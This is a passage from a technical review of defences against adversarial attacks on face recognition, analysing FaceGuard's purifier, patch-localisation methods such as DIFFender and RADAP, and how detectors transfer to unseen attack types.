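How much each part of the loss matters depends on whether the pixel errors are summed or averaged, which the paper does not specify. The formula as written uses an $L_1$ norm, which sums the errors over all 76,800 values. An average error of one grey level then adds about 300 to the loss, while the largest possible gain in cosine similarity, from −1 to 1, lowers it by only 20, so the purifier is trained almost entirely to restore pixels. If the code averages the errors instead, the same error adds only 0.004, and restoring the person's identity becomes far more important. The heatmap would then mainly show the changes that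 help the matcher, which may not be in the same places as the attacker's.

Algorithm 1 in the supplement differs from the main text in three ways. It measures the mask with an $L_1$ norm, which tends to set small values to exactly zero and would give a cleaner heatmap than the $L_2$ norm. It gives the bonafide loss as $\log(1-D(x_{pur}))$, which would train the purifier to make faces look adversarial. It also takes the purification mask from the generator, which must be a misprint, since the purifier would then have nothing to do. The bonafide loss in the main text trains the purifier in the right direction, but its slope is shallowest for purified faces that still score close to 1. Minimising $-\log(1-D(x_{pur}))$ would correct those faces most strongly.

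The purifier trains only on adversarial faces, so it isn't trained to return an empty mask for an unaltered one. A heatmap of an unaltered photo may well have bright areas, so a heatmap is not evidence of an attack unless the detector has flagged the photo. The purifier also trains against the detector, but the detector never trains on purified faces. A low detector score after purification may therefore mean only that the purifier has learned to lower the score, not that it has removed the perturbation.

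### A small example

Take a patch of 4 × 4 pixels with one colour. The matrix $\delta$ holds the true perturbation in grey levels, and $m$ holds the purifier's estimate:

$$\delta=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&6&-6&0\\0&4&-4&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad m=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&0\\0&4&-3&5\\0&0&-1&-4\\0&-2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker changed the four pixels in the middle. Dropping the signs of $m$ gives the heatmap:

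$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&0\\0&4&3&5\\0&0&1&4\\0&2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Its brightest pixel, with a value of 5, is one that the attacker never touched.

A cut-off turns the heatmap into a region $A$, which one can compare with the true region $B$. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

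It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions do not touch. In this example it depends a good deal on the cut-off:

| Lowest heatmap value kept | Pixels marked | Correctly marked | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.17 |

Cosine similarity, here calculated between the two grids instead of two embeddings, needs no cut-off:

$$\cos(\delta,m)=\frac{6\cdot4+(-6)(-3)+4\cdot0+(-4)(-1)}{\sqrt{104}\,\sqrt{75}}=\frac{46}{88.3}\approx0.52$$

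IoU and cosine similarity can give opposite results. If the estimate were exactly $-\delta$, the heatmap would mark the right four pixels and the IoU would be 1, but the cosine similarity would be −1 and subtracting the estimate would double the perturbation. Cosine similarity is therefore a better guide to whether subtraction will help, since IoU only measures whether the map is in the right place.

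### What a similarity of 0.52 means

Deb and colleagues added a generated perturbation to each of their 9,164 LFW photos and compared it with the mask from FaceGuard's purifier. The average cosine similarity was 0.52, the same as in the example. This is far above chance, since two unrelated random grids of 76,800 values would almost always have a similarity within 0.02 of zero.

It is still a fairly loose match. Any mask $m$ is the sum of a multiple of the true perturbation $\delta$ and a remainder at right angles to it. The squared cosine gives the first part's share of the mask's squared size:

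$$0.52^2\approx0.27$$

At this similarity, about 27% of the mask's squared norm lies along the true perturbation, and the rest consists of changes in the wrong places, with the wrong sign or in the wrong proportions.

The same number limits how well subtraction can restore the pixels. Ignoring clipping, and writing $c$ for the cosine similarity, the distance that remains between the purified face and the original satisfies

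$$\lVert\delta-m\rVert^2=\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\lVert m\rVert^2-2c\,\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert$$

The remaining distance is smallest, at $\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, when the mask is $c$ times as large as the perturbation. For $c=0.52$ this is about $0.85\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, so even an ideally scaled mask removes only about 15% of the perturbation's size. Subtracting a mask more than 1.04 times as large as the perturbation leaves the photo further from the original than the attack did. In the small example, the distance falls from 10.2 to 9.3.

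These figures apply to an image with a similarity of exactly 0.52, and individual images vary. Deb and colleagues ranked pairs of perturbations and masks and found that the mask was closer to the perturbation when the changes were local. Faint changes over the whole face were harder for the purifier to estimate. In their examples, ArcFace recognised the purified faces even for pairs with lower similarity, and the purifier mainly altered the eye colour and nose and reduced the perturbation on the forehead.

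Only some changes to a face move its embedding much. The feature recovery loss trains the purifier to reverse the effect of those changes on the embedding, using any pixel changes that work. A repair can therefore serve the matcher well even if it restores the original pixels poorly. This makes the heatmap harder to interpret, because a bright area shows where the purifier changed the image, and the attacker may not have changed it there.

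The 0.52 is probably also favourable, because it comes from the generator the purifier was trained on. The FaceGuard paper gives neither a cosine similarity nor a pixel-overlap score for the six test attacks. For those attacks, the only evidence of localisation is example images and, indirectly, how well ArcFace recognises the purified faces.

### Recognition after purification

Purification raises ArcFace's average TAR under attack from 34.27% to 77.46%, recovering about two thirds of the same-person pairs that the attacks had caused it to reject. The purifier was trained with FaceNet and never used ArcFace, so its repairs also work for a matcher trained differently.

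Deb and colleagues' detector missed only 46 adversarial images, so nearly all of the remaining 22.54% of failures must have gone through the purifier. A better detector would therefore hardly reduce them.

Deb and colleagues report the TAR after purification only as an average over the six attacks, so the results for individual attacks could differ widely. ArcFace already accepted about 70% of pairs under GFLM and SemanticAdv without a defence. If purification had no effect on these two attacks, a TAR of about 82% on the other four would produce the published average. For AdvFaces alone, the team plotted ArcFace embeddings of 1,456 photos of ten people. The attack moved some photos away from their own person's cluster, and purification moved them back.

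The TAR of 99.81% on real pairs is weaker evidence about the purifier, which received only the 28 real faces that the detector had wrongly flagged. If all 28 had failed to match, TAR would have fallen by roughly 0.3 percentage points, so most of them probably still matched. The result does not show what would happen if an operator purified every photo.

Stronger perturbations are easier to detect but harder to repair. As the perturbation size increased, ArcFace recognised the purified faces less reliably.

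### Whole-image noise and warps

An overlap score requires a true region to compare with, and many attacks on faces do not have one. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues write a patch attack as

$$x_{adv}=(1-M)\cdot x+M\cdot p$$

where $p$ is the patch and $M$ is a grid with 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it. The ones in $M$ are the true region. A digital attack of the form $x+\delta$ has no such grid, so a researcher has to decide how large a change must be to count. If a perturbation of FaceGuard's permitted size is spread evenly, it changes each value by about 2.8 grey levels. With a threshold of 2, the true region is the entire photo, and with a threshold of 4 it is empty.

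FGSM changes almost every pixel, so a perfect heatmap of an FGSM image would be almost uniformly bright and would not help an operator locate anything. If the purifier's heatmap instead highlights the eyes, it does not show the full extent of the perturbation, but it may show the part that most affects the matcher, which could be more useful. One test would be to restore the original pixels only inside the highlighted area and check whether the matcher recognises the person again.

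Warps cause a different problem. A row of pixels across a dark eyebrow might have the grey levels 200, 200, 80, 80, 80, 200, 200. If an attacker shifts the eyebrow one pixel to the right, the row becomes 200, 200, 200, 80, 80, 80, 200, and the difference is 0, 0, +120, 0, 0, −120, 0. The whole eyebrow has moved, but the difference is nonzero only at its two edges. Even a perfect heatmap of the differences would outline the feature and leave its interior blank, and it would not show a shifted area of smooth cheek at all.

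A more informative map of a warp would show how far and in what direction each point has moved. FaceGuard's purifier does not output such a map. It could in principle undo a warp by subtracting large values along the edges, but the generator rarely produces the examples it would need to learn this.

### Finding patches by their influence on the network

Visible patches, such as printed glasses and stickers, are much easier to localise because they have a definite outline. Several methods look for the part of the image that most influences the network's output.

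Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, used a technique called Grad-CAM. It takes the feature maps $A^k$ from one of the network's last layers and weights each by $\alpha_k^c$, the average effect of that map's values on the network's output for class $c$:

$$L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

SentiNet takes the region where a coarse heatmap exceeds 15% of its maximum and pastes it onto other, clean images. A region that makes the network classify many of them the same way is probably malicious. Averaged over three kinds of attack, the method detected 96.22% of attacks and correctly accepted 95.36% of clean images.

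With a face recognition network, however, the heatmap covered the person's face as well as the malicious patch, because a real face also strongly influences the network's answer. Chou and colleagues reduced this problem by computing heatmaps for other likely classes and subtracting the areas the heatmaps had in common. The pasting test is also better suited to attacks that force one particular answer, because a patch for obfuscation only has to prevent a match and need not give the same wrong answer on every face.

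The newer *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) splits a classifier's internal activations into "concepts", patterns that recur across images of the same class. It ranks the concepts by how much each contributes to the variation in the classifier's output, takes the top two for the predicted class, and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. It does this without checking whether the photo contains a patch.

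On Imagenette, which contains ten kinds of everyday object, the classifier recognised 94.4% to 96.0% of successfully attacked images after blurring, with patches covering 1% to 3% of the area. The method needed no information about the patch's size. Blurring only 1% of pixels left accuracy at 52% to 62%, so the mask has to cover more than that. Mehrotra and colleagues did not test faces or measure how well the blurred area fits the patch, and they warn that it may lie beside the patch. The method also blurs unattacked photos, which lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.8% to 97.9%. Accuracy could fall further on faces, since the most influential areas of a real face are likely to include the eyes.

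### Finding patches by their texture

Other methods analyse the image itself. Jedi, by Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), relies on adversarial patches usually having a busier texture than their surroundings. It measures texture by calculating image entropy separately for each small window. A 4 × 4 window has the maximum entropy of 4 bits when all 16 pixels have different grey levels.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jedi uses a sliding window to map an image's entropy and an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct typical patch shapes, to fill gaps in the marked region. Jedi sets the threshold on the map using the entropy of clean images, then replaces the marked pixels with content derived from their surroundings, a step called inpainting. *SpaNN* (2025) turns this into a detector by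 running the classifier before and after inpainting and flagging the image if its prediction changes.

Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi finds 90% of patches on average across several test collections and recovers up to 94% of successful attacks. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) use the same property more simply, by looking for areas with many edges, and reach an IoU of over 88% on photos of general scenes. None of these figures comes from faces. On a face, entropy alone could mark harmless areas with busy textures, such as hair, beards and patterned scarves, and miss a real patch with little texture, such as a plain sticker.

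### Comparing denoised versions

DIFFender, from Wei, Kang and colleagues' *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), uses a diffusion model. The team first tried ordinary diffusion purification on the whole photo, but the patch survived when they added little noise, and enough noise to destroy it also destroyed the structure of the rest of the image.

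But at a medium noise level the patch and the rest of the image behaved differently. The model restored ordinary areas in much the same way each time, while its results for the patch varied. DIFFender uses this difference to find the patch:

1. It adds noise to the photo at half the maximum level.
2. It removes the noise in a single step, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once with an empty prompt.
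3. It subtracts one result from the other, repeats the process three times and averages the differences.
4. It applies a cut-off, smooths the resulting region and enlarges it slightly.

A full run of the diffusion model then inpaints the region. Because step 2 uses only one denoising step, the system can search every photo with fairly little compute and run the slow repair only on those with a patch. Eight attacked images are enough to tune the prompts.

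Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender against two attacks on LFW with FaceNet, without retuning it for faces. GDPA optimises both the position and the content of a patch, while RHDE places ordinary stickers, such as cartoon figures, where they most disrupt recognition. The table gives the share of attacked faces that FaceNet still recognised. SAC (Segment and Complete) is an earlier network that marks patches in general photos.

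| Defence | GDPA (%) | RHDE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 42.8 |
| Jedi | 74.2 | 43.9 |
| SAC | 77.3 | 43.2 |
| DIFFender | 81.1 | 60.7 |

Jedi and SAC hardly help against natural stickers, probably because the stickers lack the noisy texture of a computed patch. DIFFender does better, but FaceNet still fails on almost 40% of the faces with stickers. FaceNet recognised every clean face in the test with each of the three defences.

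These are recognition rates, and for faces Wei and colleagues show the localisation only in pictures. Their ImageNet experiments give indirect evidence that accurate masks matter. When they tuned the prompts without the loss that compares the estimated mask with the true one, accuracy under one patch attack fell from 88.3% to 76.2%.

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the image, uses a diffusion model to restore the lost detail, and compares the result with the original. Patches change most because shrinking removes their fine patterns. The method estimates the patch's area from the number of strongly changed pixels, then slides a square of that area over the image to find where it contains the most of these pixels. On ImageNet, the average IoU was between 80% and 87% for patches covering 3% to 7% of the image. For comparison, a correctly sized square 50 pixels wide has an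 IoU of 82% if it is 5 pixels too far to one side.

For faces, Fu and colleagues show examples in which the network recognises the person again after repair, but they give no IoU. They acknowledge that their method assumes a square can enclose the patch. This limitation is serious for face recognition because a square fits adversarial glasses poorly. If the glasses cover a strip of 100 × 20 pixels, a square with the same area is about 45 pixels wide, and its IoU with the strip is at most 29%.

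### Learning to mark patches on faces

In *RADAP*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to find patches on faces. The network gives each pixel in a face photo a probability of belonging to a patch. Pixels with a probability above 0.5 form the mask, and the system covers them before passing the photo to the matcher.

To prepare the network for glasses, stickers and other shapes absent from its training data, Liu and colleagues trained it on irregular blobs made from smooth random patterns. The blobs covered 2% to 30% of the face and were filled with adversarial noise from PGD, using between 1 and 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues also gave more weight to errors near a patch's outline. With their formula, a pixel beside a straight vertical edge counts about 55 times as much as one far from any edge.

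The varied shapes improved recognition. With standard training on rectangles, a recognition network for 100 people identified 78.55% of faces with adversarial glasses. With the irregular blobs, it identified 91.20%, and the extra weight on edges raised this only slightly, to 91.39%. Deb and colleagues found a similar benefit from variety when they trained FaceGuard's detector.

To separate errors of localisation from other losses, Liu and colleagues also covered the patches using the true masks. These are the shares of attacked faces that the network identified correctly:

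| Patch | No defence (%) | Predicted mask (%) | True mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.00 | 91.39 | 91.42 |
| Sticker | 0.32 | 92.55 | 92.56 |
| Respirator mask | 0.00 | 87.46 | 87.46 |
| Random rectangles | 17.22 | 92.11 | 92.12 |
| Random irregular shapes | 6.40 | 78.86 | 78.90 |

The predicted masks were practically as good as the true ones for this purpose, so the network can't have left much of the patches exposed. Its IoU need not have been perfect, since covering a few extra pixels of skin does little harm. The attacks could also make large changes, up to 0.3 of the full range per value, or about 76 grey levels, so the results are weak evidence about perturbations of 3 or even 9 grey levels.

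An attacker who has a copy of the marking network can design patches that it fails to mark. To counter this, Liu and colleagues divide the mask into 64 square cells and cover a whole cell if the network marks more than 14 of its 196 pixels. The coarser mask hides more of the face, and accuracy with glasses falls from 91.39% to 84.72% when the attacker does not have the network.

Covering a patch removes the attack but does not restore the face behind it. Liu and colleagues applied the same marking network, without retraining, to face verification on LFW. With a small matcher trained with the ArcFace loss, TAR at 0.1% FAR was 98.20% on clean photos, 97.06% with stickers, 83.93% with glasses and 66.30% with respirator masks. A transformer-based matcher reached 95.56% with respirator masks, but the attacks on it also seem to have been weaker, since JPEG compression alone gave it 76.73%, compared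 with 0.10% for the small matcher.

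## How well detection carries over to unseen attack types

Attacks in real use can differ from a detector's training examples in four ways. The attacker may use a different method, such as warping the image instead of adding noise, or the same method at a different strength. The photos may come from another dataset, with different people, cameras and compression. The attacker may also have targeted a different face matcher, whose gradients lead the same method to produce a different perturbation.

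If a test varies only one of these, it is clear what caused a failure. A test that varies all four is closer to real use, and a good result in it counts for more, but a bad one is hard to interpret. The main experiments on faces differ a good deal in what they vary:

| Experiment | Attack method | Strength | Face dataset | Matcher under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deb and colleagues, earlier detectors | changes | not matched | CASIA-WebFace to LFW | ArcFace in the test, not stated for training |
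| Deb and colleagues, FaceGuard | changes | not matched | CASIA-WebFace to LFW, CelebA or FFHQ | FaceNet to ArcFace |
| Wang, between attacks | changes | same limit | CelebA-HQ throughout | ArcFace for the gradient attacks |
| Wang, between strengths | FGSM throughout | changes | no change reported | no change reported |

None of these experiments varies only the dataset or only the matcher.

### Detectors trained on a fixed set of attacks

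Deb and colleagues trained several earlier detectors on three gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool) and tested them on all six of their attacks. The figures are percentage accuracies at a detection threshold of 0.5. Half the images in each test were real, so random guessing would score about 50%.

| Test attack | Gong and colleagues | UAP-D | SmartBox | Massoli and colleagues, MLP | Massoli and colleagues, LSTM |
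|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (known) | 94.51 | 63.65 | 58.79 | 78.35 | 74.61 |
| PGD (known) | 92.21 | 69.33 | 62.53 | 82.52 | 86.43 |
| DeepFool (known) | 94.12 | 56.38 | 51.32 | 91.21 | 94.73 |
| AdvFaces (unseen) | 68.63 | 60.81 | 54.87 | 55.57 | 62.43 |
| GFLM (unseen) | 50.00 | 50.12 | 50.97 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| SemanticAdv (unseen) | 50.21 | 50.28 | 62.14 | 50.00 | 50.00 |

The pixel-based network of Gong and colleagues does well on the attacks it trained on and fails completely on two of the other three. All six tests used the same real faces, so one can work out roughly how many attacks it caught. With a false alarm rate $f$ and a detection rate $d$, the accuracy $A$ on a balanced test is $(1-f+d)/2$, which gives

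$$d=2A-1+f$$

The FGSM result limits $f$ to at most 11%, since $d$ cannot exceed 100%, so the network caught between 37% and 48% of the AdvFaces images. For GFLM, $d=f$, so it flagged warped faces exactly as often as real ones. An exact tie is most likely if both rates were close to zero. In that case, the network caught about 37% of the AdvFaces images, 0.4% of the SemanticAdv images and none of the warped faces.

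The network can recognise a warp, but it must be trained on examples. When the training data included all six attacks, its accuracy rose from 50.00% to 99.92% on GFLM and from 50.21% to 99.92% on SemanticAdv.

Deb and colleagues also reversed the experiment, training on AdvFaces, GFLM and SemanticAdv and testing on the gradient attacks. The same network scored 84.46% on FGSM, 57.00% on PGD and 72.32% on DeepFool. Its average on unseen attacks was 71%, compared with 56% in the first experiment, so the choice of training attacks matters as well as their number. That average is still far too low for practical use.

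### Transfer between single attacks

To study transfer between attacks, Wang's team trained a separate copy of Xception, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, for each of five attacks, using real faces and faces altered by that attack. Each attack could change a pixel value by at most 5/255, or five grey levels. The attacks included DIM and TIM, which are gradient attacks designed to transfer better between face matchers, and AdvMakeup, which uses a generative network to paint adversarial makeup on the face.

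For each attack, the table gives the percentage of 1,000 adversarial faces flagged. It includes no real faces, so a useless detector can score 0% rather than 50%.

| Test attack | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD | Trained on DIM | Trained on TIM | Trained on AdvMakeup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 71.3 | 22.1 |
| PGD | 99.9 | 100 | 99.4 | 85.8 | 19.9 |
| DIM | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 79.5 | 19.5 |
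| TIM | 49.2 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 93.2 | 23.2 |
| AdvMakeup | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 |

FGSM, PGD and DIM are practically interchangeable as training attacks. TIM is different, probably because it smooths the gradient and so produces blotchy perturbations, while the others produce fine-grained ones. Transfer between two attacks can also be much better in one direction than the other. The detector trained on TIM catches 85.8% of PGD images, but the one trained on PGD catches only 6.8% of TIM images. A single measure of how similar two attacks look would not predict this difference.

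No detector trained on a gradient attack flagged any makeup faces. The detector trained on makeup flagged about a fifth of the gradient-attack faces. This share hardly varied between the four attacks, as one would expect if the detector also flagged about a fifth of real faces. Wang's team do not report false alarm rates for this experiment, so the 20% may not reflect any ability to detect gradient attacks.

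Other detectors transfer better between gradient attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with a CLIP-based detector and eight gradient attacks on CelebA-HQ. When trained on FGSM, the detector was 99.80% accurate on PGD, 98.39% on TIM and 94.47% on TIPIM, an attack that protects a face by making it match somebody else's.

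For TIPIM, Zhang and colleagues also report a macro-F1 score of 84.39%, which looks much worse than the accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the real and adversarial classes. The F1 score of a class is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$ is the number of images correctly assigned to the class, $FP$ the number wrongly assigned to it and $FN$ the number of its members that the detector missed. The published accuracy and macro-F1 figures would be consistent with each other if about 7% of the test images were real and nearly all the errors were missed attacks.

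A detector that flagged every image in such a test would be 93% accurate, so 94.47% is less impressive than it sounds. But if the errors were missed attacks, this detector had few false alarms and missed only about 6% of TIPIM images and 2% of TIM images. The macro-F1 is low mostly because the test has few real faces, so even a few attacks mistaken for real faces greatly lower the score for that class. The experiment includes no warps, makeup or attribute changes, so it doesn't measure transfer beyond gradient attacks.

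### Transfer between strengths

Wang's team also varied the strength of a single attack method, FGSM. They trained one detector at each of six perturbation limits, measured in grey levels out of 255, and tested each detector at all six. The results are again the percentage of adversarial faces flagged.

| Test limit | Trained at 15 | Trained at 10 | Trained at 5 | Trained at 3 | Trained at 2 | Trained at 1 |
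|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 81.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 99.7 | 100 | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 54.3 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 62.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 86.8 | 0.0 | 52.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 26.6 | 0.0 | 52.9 |

At training limits of 3 and above, detectors trained on faint noise also catch strong noise, but not the other way round. Each of these detectors catches most images with noise above about half its training strength, and few below that. This would be expected if the network measures the amount of noise and places its boundary midway between none and the amount in its training images.

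Training itself failed at noise limits of 1 and 2 grey levels. The detector trained at a limit of 2 catches nothing even at that limit. Noise this small is hardly larger than the rounding in an ordinary image file, so the network may have had too little to learn from.

An attacker could therefore evade a detector trained on strong noise by using weaker noise, provided the weaker attack still works. Against ArcFace, with the match threshold set for 0.1% FAR, each of the seven gradient attacks tested succeeded in less than 2% of cases at a limit of 5. At a limit of 10, DIM succeeded in 87.44% and PGD in 34.01%. Training at 5 covers the strengths at which these attacks start to be dangerous, so it is a sensible choice. A more efficient attack could succeed with less noise, which would require training at a lower strength.

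The low success rates also limit what the transfer table shows, because nearly all of its gradient-attack images contain noise that did not defeat the matcher. These images fairly test whether a detector recognises noise patterns, but the perturbations that succeed may look different.

### Why FGSM training carried over to PGD in only one study

Deb and colleagues found that their FGSM-trained classifier missed PGD images, but in Wang's table the same transfer from FGSM to PGD works for 99.9% of images. The difference must come from the experimental set-ups.

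Wang's table gives no false alarm rates, but the detector cannot have caught every PGD image by flagging everything, because it flagged none of the makeup faces.

Attack strength is a much more plausible explanation. Wang's team used the same small limit for both attacks. Deb and colleagues do not give the limits for this experiment, but their attacks were evidently far more damaging. FGSM at a limit of 20 defeated ArcFace in only 5.17% of Wang's cases, whereas FGSM in the FaceGuard test set made ArcFace reject about 74% of same-person pairs. FGSM also changes nearly every pixel value by the full limit, while PGD changes many by less. If Deb and colleagues trained their classifier on strong FGSM noise and tested it on much fainter PGD noise, the difference in strength alone could explain the failure. The average SSIM values, 0.89 for PGD and 0.83 for FGSM, modestly support this explanation.

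Wang's team also stayed within one dataset, CelebA-HQ, while Deb and colleagues trained on CASIA-WebFace and tested on LFW. Deb's classifier evidently still recognised FGSM images after the change of dataset, but that change may have made it less able to detect new types of attack.

Finally, the networks may have learned different features. Xception had already learned general image features from ImageNet, but the FaceGuard paper does not describe its classifier in detail. Results on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photos, suggest that the type of detector matters a lot. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) compares detectors trained on FGSM and tested on PGD. Feature squeezing, which checks whether simplifying an image changes the classifier's output, had an AUC of 0.94. A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an image's neighbours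 are arranged in the network's feature space, had an AUC of 0.83, and one based on kernel density and the network's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.03.

An AUC of 0.03 is much worse than guessing. It means that a clean image scored higher than a PGD image in 97% of pairs. The features separated the two kinds of image almost perfectly, but the detector, which was trained on FGSM images, ranked them in the wrong order. The same detector had an AUC of 0.85 on DeepFool.

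Detectors trained on FGSM don't consistently catch or miss PGD attacks. From the evidence, I think most of the gap comes from perturbation strength and the rest from the network, but nobody has checked this by training both networks on FGSM and testing them on PGD images with perturbations of the same measured size.

### FaceGuard on six attacks and three datasets

In FaceGuard's own test, the photos, attacks and target network all differed from those used in training. The detector learned from CASIA-WebFace photos and from a generator trained against FaceNet. Deb and colleagues then tested it on photos from three other collections, altered by six attacks designed to evade ArcFace. The last column gives results for the strongest competitor, Gong and colleagues' network, which was trained on stored examples of all six attacks.

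| Test set | Real faces | Adversarial faces | FaceGuard accuracy (%) | Gong and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 9,164 | 54,984 | 99.81 ± 0.10 | 97.54 ± 2.82 |
| CelebA | 19,962 | 119,772 | 98.73 ± 0.92 | 94.38 ± 4.48 |
| FFHQ | 4,974 | 29,844 | 99.35 ± 0.09 | 96.89 ± 2.07 |

Even after four simultaneous changes, FaceGuard made fewer errors on average than a detector that had seen every test attack. It did slightly worse on CelebA than on LFW, while Wang's team report that their detector, trained on LFW, failed on adversarial faces from CelebA-HQ. One likely reason for the difference is that FaceGuard was trained on CASIA-WebFace, which has far more photos than LFW.

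On LFW, 44 of the 46 images that FaceGuard missed were GFLM warps, which its generator is unlikely to produce. Training on known examples still gives a small advantage on this attack. Gong and colleagues' network, which was trained on GFLM, reached 99.92% on it, compared with FaceGuard's 99.61%.

That result also implies that the competitor's false alarm rate was at most 0.16%, about half of FaceGuard's 0.31%. Most of the competitor's errors were missed attacks, and it missed about 14.5% of the AdvFaces images. A lower detection threshold might have caught more attacks but raised some more false alarms, so the two detectors could be closer at equal false alarm rates than they are in the table.

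FaceGuard's accuracy hardly varied between attacks on FFHQ, but the spread was ten times as large on CelebA. If one attack caused all of that spread, as GFLM nearly did on LFW, accuracy would be about 96.9% on that attack and 99.1% on the others. The false alarms are the same in every test, so the detector's miss rate would be about 4.5 percentage points higher on that attack than on the others. GFLM is the most likely cause, but the published figures do not confirm this.

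### How new were the six attacks?

Deb and colleagues call all six attacks unseen, which is strictly true because the detector trained on no examples of them, but the attacks were not all equally new.

AdvFaces, an earlier attack by Deb and colleagues, is the least convincing example of an unseen attack. Two of FaceGuard's three authors also worked on it, and FaceGuard's generator closely follows it, so a detector trained on that generator has in effect trained on a varied version of AdvFaces.

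For the same reason, AdvFaces is the best available test of a change of matcher. The method barely changes, but the test images were designed against ArcFace instead of FaceNet, and accuracy was still 99.84%. The dataset also changed, so the test does not isolate the matcher, but the result makes a large drop in accuracy from a new matcher alone unlikely.

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool are less similar to the attacks FaceGuard trains on because they use no trained generator, but they too make small changes to pixel values to move an embedding. GFLM and SemanticAdv are better tests of detection on new attack types because neither works by adding faint noise. FaceGuard caught every SemanticAdv image on LFW and 99.5% of the GFLM warps, so its success does not depend on the similarity to AdvFaces.

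It is less clear what the detector recognised in these two attacks. SemanticAdv passes the photo through an image-editing network, and GFLM has to recompute pixel values when it moves parts of the face. Both processes can leave traces unrelated to fooling a matcher. Running the detector on harmless edits from the same software, such as a random warp of the same size, would test for this. If it flagged those too, it would be detecting the editing. Such a detector could still be useful in a passport office, but it would cause many false alarms on a site where people retouch their photos.

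All six attacks predate FaceGuard, so its designers knew which attacks it would be tested on. An attack invented after the detector was finished would be a stricter test than one merely absent from its training set. The designers also do not say which images they used to choose the loss weights.

### Swapped faces, masks and printed photos

*Unified Detection of Digital and Physical Face Attacks* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2021), a later paper from the same group, tested FaceGuard far outside its original task. For this paper, the group assembled the GrandFake dataset, with 341,738 real images and 447,674 attack images of 25 types. These include six familiar adversarial attacks, six digital manipulations, such as face swaps and wholly synthetic faces, and 13 physical spoofs, such as masks, makeup and printed photos.

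The comparison uses detection rates at a false alarm rate of 0.2%. FFD detects digital manipulations, and LightGBM is a decision-tree method that here combines the scores of three specialised detectors.

| Detector | Adversarial (%) | Digital manipulation (%) | Physical spoof (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceGuard, original training | 99.91 | 22.28 | 0.58 | 29.64 |
| FaceGuard, retrained on all 25 types | 99.86 | 41.56 | 4.35 | 56.69 |
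| FFD, retrained on all 25 types | 76.06 | 91.32 | 87.43 | 68.25 |
| LightGBM combination | 76.25 | 81.28 | 88.52 | 85.97 |
| UniFAD | 92.56 | 97.21 | 98.76 | 94.73 |

FaceGuard's result for adversarial faces holds up well at this stricter false alarm rate, but it misses most other attacks. It flags 0.58% of physical spoofs, hardly more than the 0.2% of real faces it flags by mistake. Physical spoofs fall outside its task, because a silicone mask contains no perturbation of the kind it learned to find. Still, an operator would be wrong to read "six unseen attack types" as covering attacks in general. The 22.28% detection rate for digital manipulations also shows that FaceGuard does not flag every photo that has passed through a generative network, which partly addresses the worry about editing traces.

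The overall figures need some caution because FFD's overall rate of 68.25% is lower than its rate in each of the three categories, which is impossible for an average. The paper does not explain this. Each category may have had its own detection threshold, with another for the whole collection. Within a row, the category columns are probably safer to compare.

### UniFAD: four branches for 25 attack types

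Retraining FaceGuard on all 25 types barely helped it with spoofs. Deb and colleagues attribute such failures to a conflict within a single network. The glossy surface of a printed photo and a faint adversarial pattern have little in common, so features that help with one may not help with the other. Their remedy, UniFAD, sorts the attack types into groups and trains part of the network separately for each group:

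1. An ordinary detector with four convolutional layers trains on all 25 types.
2. For each type, the software averages the detector's internal features over many images, which gives one vector $\bar z$ per type.
3. A clustering method called k-means divides these 25 vectors into $T$ groups.
4. A new network trains with two shared convolutional layers followed by $T$ branches. Each branch learns to separate real faces from the attacks in its own group, and a final layer combines the branch scores into one.

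The clustering chooses the groups $P_1,\dots,P_T$ that minimise the squared distance between each vector and the mean $\mu_i$ of its group:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{T}\ \sum_{\bar z\in P_i}\lVert \bar z-\mu_i\rVert^2$$

Deb and colleagues settled on four groups, since five or six gave no improvement. The groups differ somewhat from the usual categories. The 13 physical spoofs form one group, but FGSM and PGD share a branch with StyleGAN, which generates entirely synthetic faces. That branch had the lowest detection rate on its own attacks but was the best at detecting other branches' attacks. Deb and colleagues suggest that learning to detect very faint changes gave it a tighter boundary around real faces. Wang's team saw the same effect when a detector trained on faint noise also detected strong noise.

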